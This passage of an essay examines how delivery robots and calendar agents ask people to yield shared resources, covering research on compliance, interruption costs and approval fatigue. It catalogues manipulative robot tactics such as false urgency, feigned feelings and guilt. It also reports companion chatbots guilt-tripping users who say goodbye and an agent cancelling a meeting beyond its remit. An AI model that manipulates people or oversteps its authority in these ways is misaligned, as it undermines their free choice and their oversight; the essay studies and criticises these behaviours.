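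In a second experiment, Sommers and Bohns told some participants that they had the right to refuse and that refusing wouldn't affect their payment. Compliance was 83% with this notice and 90% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who got the notice understood that they could refuse without penalty, but those who faced the real request didn't report feeling significantly freer to refuse than people who got no notice. Both experiments took place in a laboratory, where people expect to do what experimenters ask, and a resident has less reason to defer to a robot. Their *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (2024) found much the same gap between predicted and actual compliance for phones, for bags and in a more representative sample. Adding "you can say no" to a robot's request is therefore a weak safeguard.

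Giving people the words for a refusal seems to help more than just telling them that they can refuse. In two laboratory experiments with 535 people in all, decisions felt more voluntary to people who were given a phrase for saying no than to people who were only told that they could (Schlund, Sommers and Bohns, 2024, *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*). The robot at the lift could say, "Could I take this one? If not, just say 'next one'." The resident then doesn't have to invent an excuse, and the robot can listen for two words instead of having to interpret a "well…".

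Software agents usually ask in writing, which can increase or reduce the pressure. In *Forms of Commitment* (2026), Sommers and Bohns report that people asked on paper to consent to a phone search felt more pressured than people asked aloud. People also regarded written consent as more binding. But an email is easier to ignore than a written form in a laboratory, and strangers turn down emailed requests more often than the senders expect. The calendar agent should probably send the engineers an ordinary message that they can answer in their own words, rather than a form with a button marked "I agree to give up the room".

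### The robot at the dormitory door

In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues tested whether students would let an unfamiliar robot into a locked building. They parked a small wheeled robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, outside two Harvard dormitories where signs warned against letting others in. As people approached, it said, "Hello! Would you let me in?" If they walked on, it added, "Please!"

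Only three of 16 people who came alone let the robot in. Booth and colleagues then put a box of cookies on top, added the logo of an invented company called Robot Grub, and had the robot say it was making a delivery. This time 16 of 21 let it in. They changed the robot's appearance and words together, so it's unclear which mattered more. But people who met the plain robot often said they couldn't tell what it was for, and nobody said that of the delivery robot. People seem to have let the delivery robot in because its purpose was believable, even though it was false.

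Groups let even the plain robot inside 10 times out of 14. Booth and colleagues suggest that people felt reassured by one another's company. Someone in one group asked whether the robot had a card for the door. The robot had no suitable reply, so it repeated its request, and the group let it in anyway.

People helped the robot in 13 of the 15 encounters in which they mentioned that it might be carrying a bomb. This is limited evidence of recklessness, because the interviewers asked people who had helped what concerns they'd had, but asked those who had refused why they refused. The helpers therefore had a more direct invitation to list worries. People may also have thought of a bomb only afterwards. The sample was small, and the robot was a novelty: one student admitted that she let it in only to share the video.

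Even so, the experiment shows why a robot's pretext matters. A resident can't check what is in the box or who sent it, and most people will accept a plausible story about a delivery. When a robot lies about its errand, it also gives people a reason to doubt robots that tell the truth.

### Eight ways to press for a yes

A robot can press people in several ways, and they work by different means.

| Tactic | What the robot might say at the lift | Why it can produce a yes |
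|---|---|---|
| False urgency | "This is a medical delivery." (It's a pizza.) | The resident thinks that someone will suffer if the robot waits |
| Empty reason | "Could I go first, because I need to go up?" | It sounds like a reason to someone who is half listening |
| Feigned feelings | "I get so frightened when I'm late." | The resident pities a feeling that a designer made up |
| Guilt | "Somebody will eat a cold dinner because of you." | An ordinary refusal seems like a wrong |
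| Asking in front of others | "Will this kind gentleman let me go first?" (loudly, in a full lobby) | Refusing would look mean |
| Repeating after a no | "Are you sure? Please? It's only 30 seconds." | Agreeing is the quickest way to end the conversation |
| A small request, then a large one | "Could you press nine for me?" Then: "Could you take the next one?" | Someone who has started helping finds it awkward to stop |
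| Asking when the outcome is fixed | "May I go first?" (while rolling in) | Refusing seems pointless |

Robots don't always succeed with these tactics. In the 2021 experiments by Babel and colleagues, a cleaning robot at the station pleaded, "I'm just a poor cleaner who has to do its job", and participants found this neither persuasive nor acceptable. In the kitchen, a robot that first asked people to step aside and then asked them to leave the room got 46% to agree, about average for the gentle approaches. Promising public thanks worked well at the station, but it also draws other people's attention to anyone who refuses.

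Chatbots already use guilt on a large scale. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and two colleagues studied how popular companion apps, which offer users a simulated friend or partner, responded when users said goodbye. A goodbye is a kind of refusal, but more than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic to get the user to stay, such as making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people in the conversation much longer. People stayed more out of curiosity and anger than enjoyment, so a company that measured only how long they stayed would have mistaken annoyance for interest.

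People are also more likely to give in to a second request than askers expect. Newark, Flynn and Bohns (2014), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, had 19 students each approach 15 strangers on a university campus. The students first asked each stranger to fill in a one-page questionnaire, and 33% agreed. They then asked everyone to post a letter at a nearby post office. The students expected 18% of those who had refused the questionnaire to agree to post the letter, but 43% did.

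Newark and colleagues attribute this to the discomfort of refusing the same person twice. In a separate study, people who remembered turning someone down rated the discomfort of doing it again at 4.2 out of 7, while people who remembered being turned down guessed it would be 2.7. The campus experiment doesn't establish this explanation, because it had no comparison group that was asked only to post the letter. Posting a letter may have been more convenient for people already walking towards the post office. If the explanation is right, though, a robot that always follows a refusal with another request will get many reluctant yeses, and persistence will look effective in its logs.

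The last tactic in the table needs no persuasion. Sommers and Bohns describe research on Ohio motorists whom police had stopped and asked for permission to search their cars. Many said they had agreed because they assumed the police would search anyway, and police did search some who refused. Some participants in the 2024 lift experiment by Babel and colleagues may have yielded for the same reason.

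A calendar agent can apply most of the same pressure without a voice. If it copies the senior manager on a message asking the six engineers to give up their room, it is asking in front of the person they least want to refuse.

### Where persuasion ends

Three of the tactics in the table depend on something false or empty. The other five can work using only true statements, such as that a customer's dinner may get cold. Honesty alone therefore can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation, and philosophers disagree about what else does.

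Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. By this definition, the false medical delivery is manipulative, and so is a voice that a company has secretly tuned to sound like a child. The loud appeal in a full lobby isn't, because everyone can see what the robot is doing. The definition seems too lenient, since people often recognise a guilt trip and give in to it anyway.

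Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that is faulty by the manipulator's own standards. His account handles guilt well. A resident who keeps a stranger's soup waiting for 30 seconds has done nothing seriously wrong, so a robot that tries to make them feel ashamed is manipulating them, even if they notice. Saying "There's a hot meal for someone on the ninth floor" is fine, because it gives the resident an accurate belief and roughly the right sense of its importance. The account has more trouble with nagging, which can make refusing more tiresome than agreeing without changing what the resident believes or feels about the meal.

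Other philosophers therefore describe some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. This covers nagging and asking in front of an audience, but it could also cover every request, because the phone experiment suggests that even a bare question puts pressure on people. A workable version has to count only what the robot does to make refusing harder than it needs to be. Some awkwardness is unavoidable in asking for a favour, but the robot can avoid raising its voice, saying "please" a third time or asking in front of a crowd.

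The hardest case is a robot giving a true reason because it gets people to yield. Suppose a company tests several sentences and finds that residents yield most often to "the customer is eighty-four". Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless about reasons, choosing whatever has the desired effect without trying to help the other person see what there is reason to do. By that standard, the company is manipulating residents even if the customer really is eighty-four. On Noggle's account, the answer also depends on whether the age matters. If the customer is fit and comfortable at home, the sentence suggests frailty without evidence.

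Klenk's view seems compatible with choosing arguments partly by whether they will work, which everyone does. A doctor who wants a patient to take a medicine picks the explanation most likely to convince them, but would drop an explanation that convinced patients whom the medicine would harm. That suggests a practical test for the robot: a good reason should be much more persuasive to people who can spare the lift than to people who can't.

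The table below compares three ways of asking, using the same numbers as the earlier lift example. The chance that the person is in a hurry is 0.4. The penalty is 4 if the robot waits, and if it goes first, 10 when the person is in a hurry and 1 otherwise. The robot goes first after a yes and waits after a no. The yes rates are invented for illustration.

| What the robot says | Unhurried residents who yield | Hurried residents who yield | All who yield | Value of asking |
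|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain question | 80% | 20% | 56% | 0.96 |
| A relevant reason | 95% | 25% | 67% | 1.11 |
| A sentence that presses everyone | 95% | 60% | 81% | 0.27 |

The third sentence gets the most yeses but is by far the worst of the three, because it removes most of the information from the answer. The plain question is worth more than three times as much, even though it has the lowest compliance. A company that chose its wording by compliance alone would pick the third. To compare the wordings properly, it would have to find out afterwards who had been in a hurry, for example by asking a small sample of residents.

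A true reason that persuades a resident is therefore acceptable if it persuades because it is relevant to their decision. Companies that train language models to persuade may soon forget this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. Those conversations were about politics and were longer than any at a lift, but a company creates the same incentive when it rewards a robot each time a resident agrees.

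### What the EU AI Act forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban, in Article 5, applies only when all of these are true:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- the aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
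- they make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made
- this causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only where there is significant harm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is done openly and leaves people free to decide.

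Nearly every tactic in the table falls below this threshold. A robot that passes off a pizza as medicine deceives the resident and may well change their decision, but a 30-second wait isn't significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, but a resident who loses 30 seconds twice a week would still have a weak case.

The same words could break the law in another setting. If the false medical claim made someone with chest pains give up the lift, the harm could be severe. If burglars used a robot like the one at the dormitory, the student who opened the door might lose nothing, but the Act also covers harm to other residents. Because the ban depends so heavily on harm, it offers little protection against routine pressure. Companies and building managers therefore have to set a stricter standard themselves.

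### Conditions for a fair request

A useful standard has to be one that a building manager can test without reading anybody's mind. Three conditions cover most of the tactics.

The robot's reasons must be true and relevant. A tester can check what the robot said against the delivery record at that moment. The robot should say "urgent" only when the record shows what would go wrong if the delivery were late. It also shouldn't express feelings that its designers invented or hide a fact that would obviously change the answer. If it knows that the customer won't be home for 20 minutes, it shouldn't tell the resident that the meal is getting cold.

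People must be able to refuse without penalty, and the robot must honour their refusal. Testers can refuse in all the ways people do, by saying "no" or "well…", staying silent or stepping into the lift. Each time, the robot should wait without sighing or commenting, and it should treat that person no differently the next time they meet. Testers can also run the same scene twice, answering yes once and no once. The robot fails if it does the same thing both times. When other people are listening, the robot should ask quietly or wait.

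The robot must not repeat a request unless something has changed since the first one, such as the other lift breaking down, and the log should record that change. A softer voice or better phrasing doesn't count. However, people often refuse the terms of a request and not the whole idea, so the robot may make one revised proposal that deals with the difficulty the person raised. In the scissors case, resident B's "well…" came with an explanation, and the robot addressed it by proposing to borrow the scissors between cuts. If B refuses that too, the robot should stop, because the discomfort of refusing again could lead B to say yes without meaning it.

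A robot that meets all three conditions will get the lift less often than one that pleads. Some people will still say yes only because they find it hard to say no, and careful wording can't entirely prevent that. If the resident looks unwell or is struggling with their bags, the robot should let them have the lift without asking.

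## The burden of being asked

A robot that tells the truth, accepts every refusal and never asks twice can still be a nuisance, because even an easy question makes someone stop, listen, decide, and then find their place again in what they were doing. An agent that calculates the value of asking has to estimate this burden, and experiments on interruption give some idea of how large the estimate should be.

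### What an interruption costs

Very short interruptions slow people down. Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones of Cardiff University interrupted people on screen during a simple seven-step computer task. After only five seconds away, people took longer than usual on the next step because they had to work out where they had left off, according to Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009).

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke looked at a longer task. They asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a human resources manager and answer three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged every two minutes with a question. In one of these batches the questions were about staff, like the emails, and in the other about unrelated things, such as how many hot dogs to buy for 240 employees.

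| Average | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails alone | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People dealt with the emails faster when the supervisor kept interrupting, and made no more mistakes. Mark and colleagues think they hurried, and wrote a little less, to make up for the time they expected to lose. But after only about 20 minutes of interrupted work, they were more stressed and frustrated. An office that measured only output would conclude that the questions did no harm. The topic of the questions made no significant difference to speed, so a calendar agent can't assume that a question about meetings is harmless to someone planning one.

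Hurrying to make up for an interruption probably works less well on harder tasks. In *Do Interruptions Affect Quality of Work?*, 54 students each outlined and wrote three essays, and interruptions at either stage lowered the quality. The same question may therefore do more harm to an engineer halfway through a design than to someone answering routine emails.

People are often said to take about 23 minutes to return to interrupted work. This figure comes from observations of office workers, who typically did about two other things before going back. The 23 minutes is how long they left the original work, so a designer who counted it all as time lost to each question would greatly overstate the burden.

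In some jobs, interrupting a worker can harm someone else. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) cites clinical research that links interruptions of nurses to errors in giving medication.

### Robots that can't press the button

The CoBots at Carnegie Mellon University carried messages and objects around an office building, but they had no arms, so they needed someone to press the lift buttons. A person already waiting for the lift could do this with almost no extra effort. If nobody was there, the robot could keep waiting or fetch somebody from an office.

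Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed 50 people about whom a robot should ask for help with the lift. When there was a chance of finding someone at the lift, 60% wanted the robot to look there before trying an office. People's willingness to help depended on whether they were in a meeting, how recently the robot had last asked them, and how many times it had asked that week. They were also less willing to help again after an unnecessary trip. If they walked to the lift and found nobody else there, 69% would help again within eight hours, but only 47% would if someone else there could have pressed the button.

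The researchers built these preferences into the robot's planning. It always went to the lift first and waited. If nobody helped, it estimated the cost of trying each office by combining:

- the robot's own trip to the office
- the chance that the occupant was in, and how busy they were likely to be
- how recently and how often it had asked them before
- how likely they were to agree, and how far they would have to walk
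- the chance that their trip would turn out to be unnecessary
- the chance that they wouldn't manage to help

The robot then went to the office with the lowest expected burden. If the occupant refused or ignored it, the robot tried the next office. Each time somebody helped, the robot updated its record to treat asking that person again soon as a greater burden, so the next request tended to go to someone else.

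Rosenthal and Veloso used the solution to the ski rental problem to decide how long their robot should wait at the lift. Someone who doesn't know how long they will keep skiing can rent skis until the rent adds up to the price of a pair, and then buy. They will never pay more than about twice what they would have paid if they had known. Similarly, the robot waited for up to about as long as it expected to need to find someone in an office before going to look, so it never took more than about twice that time in total.

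In a simulation with 28 offices, a robot that only waited at the lift took an average of five minutes to get help on a busy floor and ten on a quiet one. A robot that went straight to the offices nearly always found help in under three minutes, but disturbed someone every time. The combined method's times fell between these, and it made half as many office visits as the second robot on the busy floor and 20% fewer on the quiet one. The simulated occupants' willingness to help was a random number, so these figures are rough.

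In the real robot's first trial, which covered 66 trips between floors, it waited only about a minute for help because people were following the new machine around. After the novelty wore off, it waited an average of 190 seconds before going to look for someone. A company that tests a robot for only a week may therefore wrongly conclude that people enjoy being asked.

A robot can also learn, while doing its job, how often each person is available and how accurate their answers are. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) describes a method for this. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) separates a person's general helpfulness from how busy they are at the time. In its online study, 140 people played an office worker who had to reach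 a series of computers in time to repair them. A lost mail robot sometimes asked them to show it the way. They led it to the right room 29% of the time, said they couldn't help 21% of the time, and mostly ignored it otherwise.

Their model gives the log-odds that a person will help as

*h* + *c*₁ + *c*₂*b* + *c*₃*bρ*

where *h* is the person's helpfulness, *b* is how busy they are, *ρ* is how often the robot has recently asked them, and the *c*s are constants fitted to the data. Frequency appears only multiplied by busyness. So when people had free time (*b* = 0), the number of earlier requests made no difference, but the busier they were, the less they helped a robot that kept asking. In a second study, a robot that used this model did its job 1.5 times as well as robots that ignored either the person or the situation. It also asked less often and got more help.

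A robot that models who tends to say yes will keep asking those people, so the most obliging person in the office gets the most requests. The CoBots' record of past requests counteracts this, but it covers only requests the CoBots made. A cleaning robot from another company would have no record of them.

### Sixty questions a day

Suppose twenty agents, including delivery robots, cleaning robots and calendar agents, work in an office building, and each runs into three conflicts a day. They all take their questions to the receptionist, who knows the building best. The receptionist then gets 60 questions a day, or one every eight minutes. At 30 seconds each, answering them takes half an hour.

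Recovery takes longer. Suppose that on a quiet day the receptionist needs another minute to get back to work after a question, and that each additional question that day adds one second to every recovery because the work is more broken up. Suppose too that each answer saves somebody two minutes. These figures are invented, but they show how the problem arises.

| Questions a day | Cost of each question | Receptionist's time in total | Overall gain or loss |
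|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 104 seconds | 26 minutes | 4 minutes gained |
| 30 | 119 seconds | 1 hour | 30 seconds gained |
| 60 | 149 seconds | 2 hours 29 minutes | 29 minutes lost |

An agent that uses the quiet-day figure expects each question to take 90 seconds and save 120 seconds, so it asks. All twenty agents reason the same way, and as a result the building loses a total of 29 minutes a day.

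Better measurement would only partly solve this. Agents that knew how much time their own questions really take would stop at about 30 a day, when another question would no longer save any time. At that point, all the questions together save almost nothing. The total saving is largest at 15 or 16 questions. The sixteenth saves 15 seconds on its own, but it adds a second to each of the other fifteen, which cancels the gain. No agent has a reason to count those 15 seconds, because they are added to other agents' questions.

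Economists call this a tragedy of the commons. In the standard example, each herder gains by putting another cow on a shared pasture, but the extra cow leaves less grass for the others. The receptionist's attention is a shared resource like the lift, except that none of the agents has noticed they are competing for it.

The weakest assumption is that recovery takes longer as questions accumulate. Mark and colleagues' participants worked faster when the questions kept coming, at least over about 20 minutes. In real life, part of the burden may therefore appear as stress or careless answers, which are harder for an agent to measure than lost time.

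### Approving without reading

Careless answers are easiest to see in software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that people had stopped reading the requests.

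In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one of the permission requests partway through a coding session was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They stopped about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Even the early figure is low, perhaps because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The decline is harder to explain that way, and it fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

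The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting a job. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But users are also asked about plans less often, and can easily see that a plan is worth reading.

Cookie banners are the most familiar case of this fatigue. Website after website asks visitors for permission to track them. Many people click whichever button removes the banner fastest, and the website records that as their choice even though they barely considered it.

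In the same way, the receptionist could clear all 60 questions in a few minutes by saying yes to each. Every agent's log would show quick, friendly answers, and the measured burden of asking would fall, which would encourage the agents to ask more. The answers would be worth nothing, because the agents would do what they would have done without asking, but with a record that a person had approved it.

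Anthropic largely replaced the permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. This works because a program can often recognise a dangerous command from its text and context. A lift robot couldn't use such a check to find out whether the resident has a call in two minutes. Somebody still has to ask in most conflicts over shared resources, so the number of questions matters even more.

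### Who carries the load

Questions tend to reach people when they have the least time to answer. Siwek and Świetlicka simulated a hospital with two delivery robots, using 33,079 recorded transport requests from Freiburg. Each robot trip needed staff to load the robot and receive the delivery, and sometimes to clean up afterwards. A program assigned each item to a robot or a porter with the aim of avoiding late deliveries. It therefore sent out robots mainly when the queue was long and the porters were busiest. Where porters did at least some of the loading and unloading, 46% of robot trips began when no porter was free. When the program sent out about as many robots at random, 18% did.

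The usual accounting can hide this burden. One version of the program, which ignored the help that robots need, seemed to save staff 31 minutes a day. But it displaced 11 more minutes of the porters' other duties than if they had carried everything themselves, because the robots needed help at the wrong times.

Cheon and Shin found that delivery robots in Seoul had shifted work onto shop staff. Human couriers came in and picked up their orders, but staff had to carry the robots' orders outside and load them. If they didn't open the lid promptly, the delivery platform sent repeated alerts or phoned them automatically. One worker, alone at the counter, couldn't keep up. Some shops stopped accepting robot orders at busy times.

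Cheon and Shin describe a "robot privilege" in which people routinely made way for delivery robots, partly because of the sounds the robots made. "Hello, I'm delivering, let me pass" sounds like a request, but they argue that it works as a command, as the honk does. Pedestrians couldn't switch the robot off or change its course by talking to it, and it kept coming. One robot honked repeatedly at someone who was handing out leaflets and looking at a phone, but quietly drove around a barking dog. The robots could evidently go around things, but their designers had chosen to have people move instead.

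Stepping aside for a robot once is trivial, but the same people do it every day. One delivery driver had learned that two robots came past together at lunchtime, and moved his cart out of their way in advance. Cheon and Shin observed two showcase districts over two weeks, so their study is better evidence of how the burden arises than of how common it is.

Some people can't easily step aside. Cheon and Shin write that a robot's smooth passage depends on people "quick enough to move, aware enough to notice, or deferential enough to yield". Someone with a walking frame may not be quick enough. A deaf pedestrian may not hear the honk, and a blind one may hear it without knowing which way to step. The researchers suggest that cities review how robots affect pedestrians who already have difficulty on the pavement, though they didn't follow such people through the streets.

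Being free to refuse doesn't remove this burden. For a resident with a severe stammer, saying "no, I need this one" to a robot can take as much effort as giving up the lift. A wheelchair user who is tired of the robot's questions can't avoid them by taking the stairs, as a neighbour could. Many disabilities are invisible, so the robot can't just make an exception for people who look disabled. It would do better to let everyone go first unless it has a good reason to ask. When it does ask, it should show the question on a screen as well as say it aloud, accept a wave of the hand as an answer, and take silence as a no.

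### Ways of asking less

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of questions. Zhang and colleagues found that a limit reduced the demands on simulated customers' attention, but their limit applied to each agent separately. The twenty agents in the office could each keep to three questions a day and still send the receptionist 60. The limit has to apply to the total number of questions each person receives from all agents, whoever made them. Siwek and Świetlicka suggest a similar limit for hospitals: a maximum number of calls per worker per hour.

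A shared allowance of questions can still run out by eleven in the morning, before an agent needs to ask about a water leak. Keeping part of it back for urgent questions helps, but then every agent has a reason to call its question urgent. The allowance also requires a record of who answered what and when, which some people will dislike more than the questions. Users of Electric Elves felt they had lost privacy when their agents tracked them, even though those agents belonged to their own research group.

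Agents can also save up their questions and ask them together. The calendar agent, for example, could send the engineers one message on Friday about all of next week's clashes. This doesn't work at a lift door, where the agent needs an answer right away, and people may quickly say yes to everything on a list of twenty questions. Batching can also cause delays if it combines trips without reducing the work people have to do. In the hospital simulation, robots that carried several loads at once made deliveries later on average. The extra loads were added to trips without checking that staff would be free, and each load still needed someone at both ends.

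Waiting for a pause spares people the worst interruptions. It also helps the agent, because a robot wastes time when it approaches somebody who isn't receptive, as *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018) points out. Siwek and Świetlicka tested a rule that sent out a robot only if idle staff could serve it. Calls to staff fell from 6.5 to 3.6 a day, and fewer deliveries were badly delayed, mostly because the program used the robots less. But the rule rarely changed anything when reports of who was free were ten minutes old.

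A pause may also be the only rest someone gets. Nanavati and colleagues found that frequent requests did no harm in people's free time, which could tempt a designer to have agents ask questions during every coffee break. And if twenty agents are waiting for the receptionist to finish a phone call, they will all ask at once.

Asking the least burdened person can make a large difference. If the 60 questions went to twenty people instead of one, each would get three a day, and by the same arithmetic the building would gain 28 minutes instead of losing 29. But most questions about shared resources can't go to someone else, because only resident B, for example, knows how long B needs the scissors. Even when several people could answer, an agent may wrongly assume that the person who never complains has time to spare.

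A standing permission lets people answer once for many occasions. Residents might agree that robots have priority for the lift before seven in the morning, though one resident can't agree to this for neighbours, who may leave for work at half past six. People who are tired of questions may also give away too much. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active users had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and Anthropic judged that nearly all of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Permissions should therefore be narrow and should expire. If each one ends with a request to renew it, people will soon approve the renewals without reading them. It's safer for a permission to lapse without a prompt, so that the robot goes back to waiting its turn until somebody chooses to renew it.

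Finally, agents can turn repeated answers into a local rule. If residents have told the robot to go ahead on nineteen early mornings out of twenty, it hardly needs to ask on the next. This saves everyone a question, and the rule fits the building better than one the manufacturer wrote in advance. But the rule may be wrong if the answers are misleading. Some residents may have said yes because refusing felt awkward, and others may not have been listening. The record leaves out people who took the stairs to avoid the robot. An agent can also generalise too far from a few examples, as an Electric Elves agent did when it cancelled a meeting with the division director.

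The building manager should therefore post a proposed rule beside the lift, with a simple way to object, for a few weeks before the robot starts to follow it. After that, the robot should occasionally ask someone whether the rule still suits them, because tenants and working hours change. It should also drop the rule for anyone clearly in a hurry at ten to seven.
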